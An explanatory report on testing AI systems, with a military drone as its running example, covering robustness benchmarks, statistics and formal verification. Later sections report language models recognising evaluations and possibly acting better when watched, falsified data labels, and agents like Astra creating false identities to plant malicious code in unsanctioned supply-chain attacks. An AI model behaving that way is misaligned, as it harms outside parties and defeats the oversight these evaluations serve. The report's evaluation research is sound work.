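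The usual starting point is the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which developers intend a system to work. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, turned one into tests for a driverless regional train, whose camera network marks the pixels that show track. They listed six kinds of condition that the network must cope with: sensor noise, poor lighting, dust or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. Each condition i has a test set Dᵢ and a minimum score vᵢ, and the network passes if

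PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every i.

PI is a performance measure, here how well the marked pixels overlap the real track. Experts in safety, AI and railways set the minimum PI for each condition according to how likely and how dangerous it is. The train's list of conditions includes fog, which would not be relevant to a vehicle that never leaves a factory.

For the drone, a first attempt might include six factors:

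- visibility, from 200 m to 10 km;
- the height of the sun, from just below the horizon to 60 degrees;
- shadows, from none to hard-edged;
- traffic, from empty streets to a jam;
- lorries, from none to a third of all vehicles;
- the hidden part of the target, from none to 60 per cent.

Six factors with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and a five-minute flight in each would take about 1,300 hours. Some combinations are also impossible, such as hard shadows in thick fog.

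Discarding impossible scenes can change how often a condition appears in the test. Suppose a tester draws fog in 20 per cent of scenes and hard shadows in half of them, independently, then discards every scene with both because the combination is impossible. Only 11 per cent of the remaining scenes have fog, so the share of scenes with the condition the tester most wanted to examine has nearly halved. The tester can keep fog at 20 per cent by drawing the weather first and then drawing shadows that are possible in that weather.

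Testers can then sample conditions from the set or search it for failures. Sampling draws conditions about as often as the drone will meet them, so the results estimate how it will perform in service. A search uses earlier results to choose conditions that are more likely to cause failures. It finds more failures per flight, but its failure rate doesn't estimate how often the drone will fail in service.

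### Corruption benchmarks and scenario languages

ImageNet-C, an early image benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. It gave researchers a common way to measure robustness, but it adds fog without accounting for how far away each object is. 3D Common Corruptions, a successor from 2022, uses the depth of the scene to make the fog thicker with distance. Benchmarks of this kind mostly start from existing images, so testers have little control over details such as the number of lorries or how the traffic moves.

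Scenario languages provide that control. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a programming language in which each program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over the behaviour of the moving objects in them. A simulator turns each sampled scene into images. If a tester placed a dozen cars at random, some would face sideways and others would overlap. Scenic avoids this partly through defaults, such as placing cars on roads and facing them in the direction of traffic, and partly through constraints. A hard constraint holds in every scene, and a soft one holds with at least a stated probability.

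The line

`Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))`

puts a car 20 to 40 m ahead of the viewer and up to 10 m to either side. Small mistakes are easy to make. Adding `facing Range(-5, 5) deg` looks as if it would let the car sit up to 5 degrees askew on its road, but Scenic measures that angle from north unless the programmer ties it to the direction of the road.

Testers can write a program that specifies what they know about a scenario and leaves the rest open. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a program for bumper-to-bumper traffic that sets a particular distribution for the gaps between cars but allows the location to be any three-lane road in a city. Testers can also start from a single failure and vary one feature at a time to find its cause.

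Such programs can also help with repair. Fremont and colleagues found that a car-detection network did much worse when one car partly hid another. They replaced some of its training images with generated scenes of overlapping cars, keeping the total the same. Performance on overlapping cars improved greatly, and performance on the original test images did not decline. This is encouraging for known weaknesses, but the method depends on someone having identified the weakness first.

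### Average, worst case and probability of failure

Testers can ask three different questions about the same set of conditions. Let s(e) be the drone's score under conditions e, and let D be the distribution that describes how often each condition occurs. Then:

- average performance is the mean of s(e) over D;
- the worst case is the lowest s(e) anywhere in the set;
- the probability of failure is the chance, under D, that s(e) falls below some acceptable minimum.

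Suppose the drone's completeness is 62 per cent in the baseline town and testers try three variations. For simplicity, every flight in the same conditions gets the same score.

| Conditions | Share of missions | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Dusk | 60% | 61% |
| Heavier traffic | 30% | 60% |
| Fog | 10% | 30% |

Average completeness is 0.6 × 61 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 57.6 per cent. The worst case is 30 per cent. If the commander needs at least 50 per cent, the probability of failure is 10 per cent.

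The average and the probability of failure both depend on the weather records. If fog covered 20 per cent of missions and dusk only 50, the average would drop to 54.5 per cent and the probability of failure would double. The worst case would stay the same, but it depends heavily on which conditions the set includes, because adding one thicker grade of fog could reduce it to zero. Where each mission can only pass or fail, the average pass rate and the probability of failure give the same information.

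### Rewording a request to a language model

People word the same request to a language model in many ways and make typing mistakes, and older models handled this variation badly. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects earlier results, including a gap of up to 76 percentage points between formats that differed only in details such as spacing and capital letters. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the best and worst prompts were 45.48 points apart, and the worst scored 9.38 per cent. These are gaps between the best and worst results, so they are not directly comparable with an average loss.

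In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, altered in ways that leave the right answer unchanged. Within each group of changes, they selected the one that lowered the score most. The table gives that loss in percentage points, averaged over the six sets, for three of the models.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Special characters before or after | Added context | Paraphrase |
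|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might lose less with more. The small losses from paraphrase may also make the models look more robust than they are. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and, as Romanou and colleagues point out, may have made the questions easier for models to answer. Typing errors are closer to what people really send, and they lowered the score of every model in the study by at least six points.

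Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, show a similar pattern. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests made tools fail at random, changed names and data formats in the tools' interfaces, and reworded the instructions. Most models handled the tool failures and interface changes almost perfectly, though the tests covered only a few of the changes an agent might meet. Rewording still separated good models from bad ones, and the newest models were only modestly better.

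Researchers disagree about whether rewording matters when comparing models. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased six benchmarks for 34 models. On average, a model gave differing answers to 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models' scores fell, but the rankings hardly changed. Romanou and colleagues report that a single perturbation changed the ranking in 63 per cent of cases. These findings can both be right, because one swap between two closely matched models changes a ranking, while the correlation that Lunardi and colleagues calculated stays high as long as strong models remain above weak ones.

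A consistent model is not necessarily accurate. In Lunardi and colleagues' study, the more consistent of the smaller models tended to be less accurate, while consistency and accuracy rose together among the larger models.

### DARPA's 5 per cent target

DARPA's 5 per cent limit on performance loss applies to what it calls semantic variations, which are changes to the content of a scene, such as how vehicles move or what types they are. Setting a number was useful in itself, because Roth and colleagues found no agreement among policymakers on how to measure robustness or how much is enough.

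The target allows a fall from the baseline of 62 per cent to 58.9 per cent if the 5 per cent loss is relative, or to 57 per cent if it is measured in percentage points. The drone in the earlier example averaged 57.6 per cent, so it meets the target only under the second reading. If the target applies to the worst variation instead of the average, the drone misses it by a wide margin under both readings.

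Testing for a loss this small takes many flights. The calculation is simplest if each mission either succeeds or fails. Let p₁ be the success rate in the baseline and p₂ the rate in the varied scenes. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of independent missions in each condition is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

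With p₁ = 0.62 and p₂ = 0.57, n is about 1,500, so the two conditions together need about 3,000 missions, or 250 flight hours at five minutes per mission. With p₂ = 0.589, n is about 3,900 and the total is 650 hours. A simulator can run that many missions, but a live exercise at a military base probably can't.

A small test can make a brittle drone look robust. With 100 missions per condition, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 14 percentage points, so even if the test shows no loss, the true loss could be well above the target. Failing to find a significant loss does not show that the loss is below the target. If the drone's true loss is two points, showing with similar confidence that it is below five would take about 4,100 missions per condition.

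Pairing the missions saves much of this work. Testers fly the same simulated mission with and without the variation and count only the missions whose result changes. If the variation turns 10 per cent of missions from success to failure and 5 per cent from failure to success, the net loss is still five percentage points, but about 470 pairs are enough to detect it.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran paired tests on agents that operate a desktop computer. They ran each task three times in the normal environment, then replaced two of those runs with runs that had cosmetic changes to the screen. Their results show how much an assessment of robustness depends on the measure used.

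| Agent | Loss in average success | Loss in tasks solved three times out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.7 points (3.8% relative) | 5.5 points (9.0% relative) |
| GPT-5 | 1.5 points (2.6% relative) | 3.8 points (8.4% relative) |
| Kimi 2.5 | Gain of 0.8 points | 0.2 points (0.6% relative) |

On average success, all three agents would meet a 5 per cent target, whether it is read as percentage points or as a relative loss. On the stricter measure, Claude misses the target under both readings, and GPT-5 misses only the relative one. The averages somewhat understate the losses, because one run in three had no cosmetic changes. If that run was typical, Claude lost about four points in the altered environments, a relative loss of 5.8 per cent.

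Kimi looks the most robust, but at baseline it solved only 36 per cent of the tasks in all three attempts, compared with Claude's 61 per cent. An unreliable system has less performance to lose, so a limit on degradation needs to be paired with a minimum score. DARPA had separate performance targets.

### Omitted factors, simulator error and correlation

A list of conditions covers only what its writers thought of. The drone's six factors leave out wet roads that reflect headlights, market awnings, and snow on the roofs of cars. Schnitzer and colleagues concede that it is hard to show that such a list is complete, and they propose a further search for unknown conditions that degrade the network, with its own test set and minimum score. This reduces the problem, but the search can find only conditions that the testers' tools can generate.

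Real pictures of rare conditions such as fog are scarce, so testers generate them with simulators. Simulators add their own errors, and a network may behave differently on generated fog than on real fog. For the train, Schnitzer and colleagues ask for two checks. The network should score about equally well on real and synthetic pictures, and the patterns of activity inside it should also be similar. The second check is useful because a network can score equally well on both sets while making different mistakes on each. The two sets should also match in other respects, such as the share of pictures with objects on the track, or a difference in results could have several causes. Both checks need real pictures, however, and a simulator that passes them in clear weather may still render fog badly.

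Conditions also combine, so dusk or light fog alone might lower the drone's success rate by two points, but both together by 20. One test per condition would miss this unless testers had listed the combination as its own condition. Flying all 15,625 combinations is expensive, but 25 well-chosen flights can include every pair of values of the six factors, though testers would have to adjust the plan to avoid impossible pairs. These flights are a cheap first screen, because one flight per pair is far too few to measure a success rate and the plan could still miss problems that arise only when three factors combine.

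The figure of 1,500 missions assumes that the missions are independent, but missions can be correlated, just as conditions can. For example, 50 flights over the same town encounter the same streets and parked cars. If testers fly 50 missions in each of 30 towns, and the correlation between missions in the same town is 0.05, the 1,500 flights give about as much information as 435 independent ones. The best remedy is to fly fewer missions in each town and cover more towns.

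When test questions already fall into related groups, the analysis can allow for this. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compares how four language models respond to 262 questions about decisions that involve protection and to paraphrases of those questions. It calculates the margins of error by resampling the 34 families of related questions instead of individual questions. None of the models changed its behaviour by a statistically reliable amount. The paraphrases had passed a filter that discarded 23 of the original 285, so the result applies to fairly careful rewording.

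### Separating bad weather from enemies

Schnitzer and colleagues divide robustness into resistance to natural variation and resistance to deliberate attack, and they test the train's network only for the first. They leave out attacks because, according to the train's risk analysis, the likelihood that anyone would craft images or patterns to fool the network is negligible, and because researchers still question the benefit of hardening networks against such attacks. The safety case would therefore contain a written argument that attacks are not relevant, and a team of experts would have to approve that argument.

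This is reasonable for a regional train, because a person who wants to harm the passengers has easier ways to do it than painting a pattern that confuses the track detector. But the argument rests mostly on likelihood, so it does not hold for a military drone, whose opponents have good reason to attack it. The doubt about hardening applies better to the drone, since robust image networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures. That may justify defending the drone by other means, such as a second sensor, but not ignoring attacks.

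DARPA's definition requires both kinds of robustness, but developers could meet it with a separate argument for each. A probability of failure makes sense for fog because weather records show how often fog occurs. Attacks are better handled separately because opponents adapt to whatever weakness they find, so attacks have no fixed frequency.

An opponent can also choose among natural conditions. Enemy soldiers who learn that the drone finds only 30 per cent of its targets in fog can wait for fog before moving their vehicles. The fog is still a natural variation, since the soldiers have not altered the vehicles or the images. But the drone's average of 57.6 per cent no longer applies, because it was calculated for fog on one mission in ten.

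*One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows the same effect on a leaderboard for embedding models. In a simulation, one party gave its own model its best prompt and gave rival models either their default prompts or their worst ones. Although every prompt was ordinary, the rankings changed, even when the rivals kept their defaults.

DARPA's test partly covers this case, because a team acting as the enemy chooses the semantic variations. A safety case that treats weather and attacks separately would need a further claim about natural conditions that an opponent selects. The relevant figure for that claim is the worst case within the design domain, which is 30 per cent for the drone in the example.

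## Testing behaviour against a specification

The drone can violate its specification even if every part passes its own tests. Suppose the camera network takes half a second to recognise a wall, but the route planner was designed for a delay of a tenth of a second. The drone will turn too late when it is flying fast. Engineers therefore have to test the whole system as well as its parts.

*A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes verification, which checks a design and its implementation against the stated requirements, from validation, which checks that the system does what people want from it. The drone that reports a red SUV in every square of a grid would pass verification but fail validation. The survey also found that existing methods can partly check neural networks and rule-based components separately, but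 some systems that combine the two need new methods.

### Searching for a failure

Falsification is a search for a flight that breaks the specification. A simulator flies the drone in some conditions, and a program calculates the flight's margin, which is positive for a pass and negative for a fail. The program then chooses new conditions that seem likely to give a lower margin, and the process repeats until the program finds a failure or runs out of time.

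Unlike a pass or fail result, the margin shows how close a flight came to failing, so it can guide the search. Suppose the margin is 2.4 m in still air, 1.5 m in gusts of 4 m per second and 0.6 m in gusts of 8 m per second. All three flights pass, but the margin falls by 0.9 m for every extra 4 m per second of gust speed. The search therefore tries a gust of 11 m per second and, if the trend holds, gets a margin of about −0.08 m.

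A single failure refutes the claim that the drone always meets its specification in the simulator. Engineers should still try to reproduce the failure on a test range, because the simulator may exaggerate gusts.

Finding no failure proves much less. Suppose the drone cannot see overhead wires when the sun is directly behind them, which happens in 1 in 10,000 possible conditions. The margin stays large until the sun reaches that angle, so it cannot guide the search towards the failure. A thousand flights in random conditions would miss the failure about 90 per cent of the time.

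Relying on the overall margin can also make the search miss a failure. Only the clause with the smaller margin sets the overall margin, so a search may keep reducing the clearance from walls and never reveal a weakness in the reports. Engineers can avoid this by searching for failures of each clause separately, since breaking either one breaks the specification.

If a search finds no failures, engineers can say only that this method found none in this simulator in the time available. That result is more informative if the same search quickly found failures in an earlier version of the drone.

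### Proving a property of a model

Model checking replaces the drone with a simplified mathematical model and examines every state that the model can reach. Suppose the model divides the street in front of a keep-out zone into 20 cells, each 5 m long. The drone starts from a hover in the furthest cell, and its speed towards the zone is always zero, one or two cells per second. It may change its speed by one each second, but within three cells of the zone it must slow down by one each second until it stops. With 20 positions and three speeds, there are only 60 states to check.

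The closest approach begins four cells away at full speed:

- the drone keeps its speed for a second and is then two cells away;
- the rule cuts its speed to one, and it moves to the last cell before the zone;
- the rule cuts its speed to zero, and it stops there.

No other sequence of choices takes the drone any closer, so the model never enters the zone. Unlike a search, this argument covers every possible flight of the model.

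Now suppose the real drone takes one second to respond to a command to slow down. When it is two cells away at full speed, it covers both cells before it starts to slow, so it enters the zone. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a drone that responds faster.

Realistic models are also much larger. Ten cars that can each be in 100 places multiply the number of states by 10²⁰. Tools can group many states together, but nobody can list every image the camera might record, so engineers usually replace the camera network with an assumption about its errors.

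That assumption can determine the result. If the network misses a wall in 1 per cent of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in three particular frames in a row is one in a million. But fog that hides a wall in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so the true figure could be close to one in 100.

Renkhoff and colleagues describe a "shield" that engineers derive from a specification in temporal logic. The shield either replaces the network's unsafe actions or limits the network to safe ones. This makes verification easier, because engineers can verify the shield without analysing the network. However, a shield derived from the model with the faster response would let the real drone into the zone.

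### Counting failures

Statistical testing estimates how often the drone fails, without requiring a model of how it works. Testers fly it in conditions that occur about as often as they will in service, then count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out any rate that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate that remains, known as the 95 per cent upper bound, is

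1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, so demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many flights. The times below are for five-minute missions.

| Failure rate to rule out | Flights needed, with no failures | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 28 years |

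Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Bosch and colleagues interviewed a driver-assistance architect whose target is one failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about 300 million hours without a failure, which 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years to complete.

Testers also have to decide in advance when to stop. If they allow one failure, showing a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 473 flights instead of 299. Repeating the 299-flight test until the drone completes it without a failure can mislead a team, because a drone that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 40 per cent chance of passing within ten attempts, without any improvement.

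Stopping an evaluation when its estimate is precise enough does less harm than stopping when the result looks good. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a tool that ends language model evaluations once their estimates are precise or stable enough.

The upper bound applies to the mix of conditions in the test, so it can hide a higher failure rate in one of them. If a tenth of the 299 flights were in fog, those 30 or so flights without a failure support an upper bound of 9.5 per cent for fog. A commander told that the drone fails less than 1 per cent of the time might reasonably expect a tighter bound than that in fog.

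### Bounding the next flight's margin

Conformal prediction uses the margins of past flights to bound the margin of the next one. Suppose testers fly 99 missions and the fifth-lowest margin is 0.4 m. If the next flight is just like the others, its margin is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the margins are ranked. The chance that it falls below 0.4 m is therefore at most 5 in 100, so testers can predict with 95 per cent confidence that it will be at least 0.4 m.

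The method works for any distribution of margins, but it requires the flights to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change the probability of any sequence of results. Independent flights in the same mix of conditions are exchangeable. So are 100 missions that testers plan together and fly in random order, even if they plan exactly ten of them for fog.

A change of environment breaks this condition. Suppose the testers flew all 99 missions in summer and the next one takes place in November fog, which reduces every margin by 1 m. The drone's margin will now fall below 0.4 m whenever it would have been below 1.4 m in summer. If 30 of the 99 summer flights had margins below 1.4 m, the chance of falling below the 0.4 m bound is about 30 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

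The best remedy is to fly new test missions in fog. If engineers can show that fog never reduces the margin by more than 1 m, they can instead subtract 1 m from the bound. The resulting bound of −0.6 m is valid but no longer predicts a pass.

Even when the flights are exchangeable, the 95 per cent is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the 99 test flights. An unusually lucky set of test flights will give a bound that is too high. The bound is also the same for every flight, so predicting which flights will fail requires other methods.

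### Checking the assumptions in flight

A runtime monitor can check some of these assumptions while the drone flies. The simplest kind compares measurements with limits, such as a minimum visibility of 200 m. But sensor readings are sometimes wrong, and some departures from the design domain matter more than others.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, link a network's uncertainty to its operational design domain. Their example is a car that parks itself and must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving. They start with the car's abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and identify the conditions that affect each one. They then use a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to cause an accident, to find which measurable conditions matter. They divide fog, for example, into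 five grades, the worst being visibility below 60 m.

The fault tree becomes a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each. Experts supply most of the initial probabilities, and engineers can revise them using data from simulations or operation. The network also includes test results, how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, and how much the detector's outputs vary when parts of it are randomly switched off. While the car drives, the monitor enters the current weather, light and speed, then calculates a new confidence score.

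A simplified version for the drone shows why this can be better than a fixed limit. Suppose its network is right 99 per cent of the time in clear air and 70 per cent in fog, and fog is present on one flight in ten. Before take-off, the confidence score is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 70 = 96.1 per cent. The fog sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not there is fog. When it reports fog, the chance of real fog is

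(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 per cent,

so the score drops to 84.5 per cent. An operator could let the drone continue to search but require a second look before it reports a vehicle.

The score depends on accurate probabilities, and Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's learned limits show how these could be wrong. They used simulation records to refine the boundaries of the car's design domain. Under one set of the resulting rules, a fast car in heavy rain is inside its domain when visibility is 2.6 km or less, but outside it when visibility is better. That is probably a quirk of the simulations, not evidence that poor visibility makes the car safer. The car-parking system is a proof of concept, and showing whether low scores come before failures would require trials on real cars.

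The score will also stay high if the drone's network is confused by something that no variable represents, such as glare from wet roads.

### Systems that can recognise a test

The drone has no obvious way to distinguish a test flight from a mission if the surroundings look the same. But a language model may notice small clues that it is being tested, such as an error in a simulated web page, and change its behaviour. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, though the term doesn't imply consciousness. They usually measure it by counting how often the model says in its chain of thought (the text it writes while working on a task) that it may be in a test.

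If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test runs are not representative of its work for real users, however many runs there are. Testers can copy the task, the tools and the users' wording, but the model could still recognise the test from a clue they missed.

Reported rates of evaluation awareness vary widely with the model and the test. In March 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a biology test and warned it that a high score would lead to "unlearning". According to eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test* (2025), the model mentioned being evaluated in 33 per cent of runs in one version. Models that did not write out their reasoning first mentioned it in 1 per cent or less under similar conditions. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during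 one experimental training run.

A model can say it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic tried to find out whether recognising tests affected the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which called out tests or refused to answer about 13 per cent of the time. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how researchers suppressed the patterns inside the network that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

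Mentions of being evaluated have become more common in some later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes Apollo's results for Astra, released in September 2026. At one high reasoning setting, 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples mentioned being evaluated, compared with 27.7 per cent of GPT-5.5's. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of evaluation awareness.

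In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval for that rate is narrow, at 0.10 to 0.27 per cent. But Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often mentioned being evaluated and the testing period was short.

A rough calculation shows why more runs would not have helped. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and behaves as it would in service the rest of the time. If it recognises a share a of the tests and misbehaves in a share f of all runs, its rate in service is

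f / (1 − a).

With f at 0.17 per cent, the true rate would still be low, at 0.34 per cent, if the model recognised half the tests, but it would be 17 per cent if the model recognised 99 per cent of them. The chain of thought shows only the share of tests that the model mentions recognising. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

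Another approach is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation as it was, and had Astra and Sol each write a new final turn, with another model simulating the tools. A judge model then tried to pick the real task from a pair containing the original and Astra's new version. It picked the new version 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell the difference.

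Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour in 34 of these tasks and Sol in 73, a reduction of 53 per cent. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of the tasks and Sol in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of this, the reduction was about 57 per cent, so Astra's stated awareness of being evaluated does not explain its better result. However, a model may have recognised an evaluation without saying so, and OpenAI cautions that outside customers use the models differently from its staff.

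### Agents that go outside their scope

A model can also behave worse when it recognises a simulation, since it may treat attacks on simulated targets as harmless. AISI had to consider this when it tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of a hacking exercise. The specification resembles the rule about keep-out zones. If a(t) is the target of the agent's action at time t and S is the set of targets in scope, then a(t) must belong to S throughout the run.

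*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by AISI. The agent has to break into a practice computer, and its instructions list the networks in scope. It receives a summary of earlier attempts, all of which failed, and finds that it seems to have internet access by accident. Another language model simulates the response to everything the agent does, so the agent cannot reach any real system. AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous hacking.

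The agent may then attempt a supply-chain attack, in which it plants malicious code in software that the target uses. In a typical case, Astra found an open-source program that seemed to match part of the target and wrote malicious code for it. Astra then created an account under a false identity and asked the program's maintainer to accept the code.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completed-attack rates of 29.2 per cent for a pre-release version of Astra, 6.3 per cent for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Souly and colleagues do not state the number of runs behind each rate. They wrote 100 scenarios, ran each five times, and set aside the ten that had most often led Astra out of scope in early testing. If these rates come from the other 90, Astra and Sol each had about 450 runs.

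The table gives 95 per cent intervals on that assumption. Five runs of one scenario are not independent, so the last column shows the extreme case in which repeated runs add no information and the sample size is the number of scenarios.

| Test | Rate | Interval if runs are independent | Interval if only scenarios count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, main test | 29.2% | 25–34% | 21–39% |
| Sol, main test | 6.3% | 4–9% | 3–13% |
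| Astra, ten selected scenarios | 26 of 50 (52%) | 39–65% | 25–78% |
| Astra, same ten with an explicit limit | 4 of 49 (8%) | 3–19% | 1–38% |

The gap between Astra and Sol in the main test is too large to be due to chance, even in the extreme case. The zero for GPT-5.5 is less certain because it comes from a smaller set of scenarios. If there were 50 independent runs, for example, the upper bound on its rate would be 5.8 per cent, close to Sol's rate.

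The rates measure how often the models completed an attack in scenarios that AISI wrote to provoke one, so they do not estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. But they understate how often the models broke the rule in these scenarios. Creating a false identity on an outside website is already out of scope, and some runs ended at that stage because the agent could not get past a simulated check for human users.

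It is also somewhat unclear what the specification prohibited. In one published example, the instructions list two networks as in scope and a few other systems as out of scope, and the internet is on neither list. Souly and colleagues call the attacks a clear violation, which is how most people would read the instructions, but Astra sometimes reasoned that nothing had explicitly forbidden them. For the last row of the table, AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell sharply, which means a gap in the wording caused much of the problem. Four attacks remained, and these are the clearest violations in the study.

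Astra also asked for permission, but this gave little protection. In the ten selected scenarios, it asked for approval of a particular action at least once in 82 per cent of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automated reply always told Astra to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as permission.

Astra often questioned whether its surroundings were real, and it sometimes gave its belief that they were fake as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the high attack rate. But Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and some of its evidence that things were fake was wrong. It once called a 64-character string suspicious because it had counted 63 characters. An earlier, less realistic version of AISI's test produced attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), according to OpenAI's system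 card. If disbelief were the main cause, we would expect the more realistic test to produce fewer attacks, but it produced more. This is weak evidence, because AISI also changed other parts of the test.

Other models have behaved similarly on the real internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI exercise in July. Most of these runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and some used Sol. Willison quotes AISI's own paper, which reports 19 instances across 122 attempts; the two figures are compatible if some runs contained several instances. AISI knew of no resulting harm. The incident shows that agents can act out of scope when the targets are real, though it does not confirm Astra's rate.

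OpenAI's own test of whether models stay in scope ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted an easier but unauthorised way to get the answer. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the planted systems in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warned that Astra's zero on this test does not show that it would respect every limit in practice.

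The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra improved most on tests that resemble the Hugging Face break-in and much less on broader ones, as if OpenAI had fixed known failures without fixing their cause. It describes the improvement in realistic office tasks as only two- to threefold, which is correct for the version in which the models received a policy on when to ask for approval. Unwanted outcomes in that version fell from 8.0 to 3.0 per cent. Without the policy, they fell more than fivefold, from 18.8 to 3.4 per cent. OpenAI says it built no training tasks to target its test, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training. AISI's result is still evidence against a general improvement in staying within scope, because Astra did worse than Sol on a closely related rule.

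## Forecasting success and failure on individual tasks

Testing might show that a drone completes 80 per cent of its missions, but an operator about to launch it wants to know whether this mission will succeed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the problem with six imaginary self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5 per cent of journeys. One car's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is. Two more depend on both, and the last two fail in no simple pattern. A passenger can check a map before deciding whether to take the first car, but has no similar way to predict whether either of the last two will complete the journey.

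### Using a system selectively

Suppose system A succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks, and nobody can see any pattern in its failures. System B succeeds on only 70 per cent, but an operator can recognise all of those tasks in advance. Given 1,000 tasks, A gets 200 wrong. B's operator gives it only the 700 tasks it will complete correctly and has people do the other 300. Giving A fewer tasks would still leave it failing about one in five, because its operator cannot pick out the ones it will fail.

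Whether B is the better choice depends on how bad an undetected error is compared with having a person do a task. If people make no mistakes and both systems cost nothing to run, the choice is between A's 200 undetected errors and B's 300 tasks done by people. B is then better if an error is more than one and a half times as bad as having a person do a task. This is true when an error means soldiers stop the wrong car, but may not be when it means a holiday photograph is sorted wrongly.

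### Three kinds of predictability

People call a system predictable for at least three reasons:

- the same input always gives the same output;
- an outside model can forecast whether the system will succeed at a given task;
- a human operator can forecast this.

Many language models lack repeatability because their developers configure them to choose words partly at random. Repeatability affects whether an operator can reduce system A's failures by running it more than once. If A has a one-in-five chance of failing on each attempt, running it three times and taking the majority answer raises its success rate to at least 89.6 per cent. If A always fails on the same fifth of tasks, repetition produces the same wrong answers.

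A repeatable output can still be wrong. If a network labels every vehicle "SUV", anyone can predict its next output, but predicting whether that output is correct requires working out whether the vehicle is an SUV, which is the task the network was built for. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the general point that simple systems can be easy to explain without being easy to rely on.

The outside model, often called an assessor, learns from records of past successes and failures. It uses a description of the task to estimate the probability that the system will succeed. A system can also estimate its own chances, but it usually has to attempt the task first. Training a language model on human preferences can also make its estimates worse.

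### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the tasks to which it gives a probability of q, a share q succeed. The Brier score is the average of

(p − v)²,

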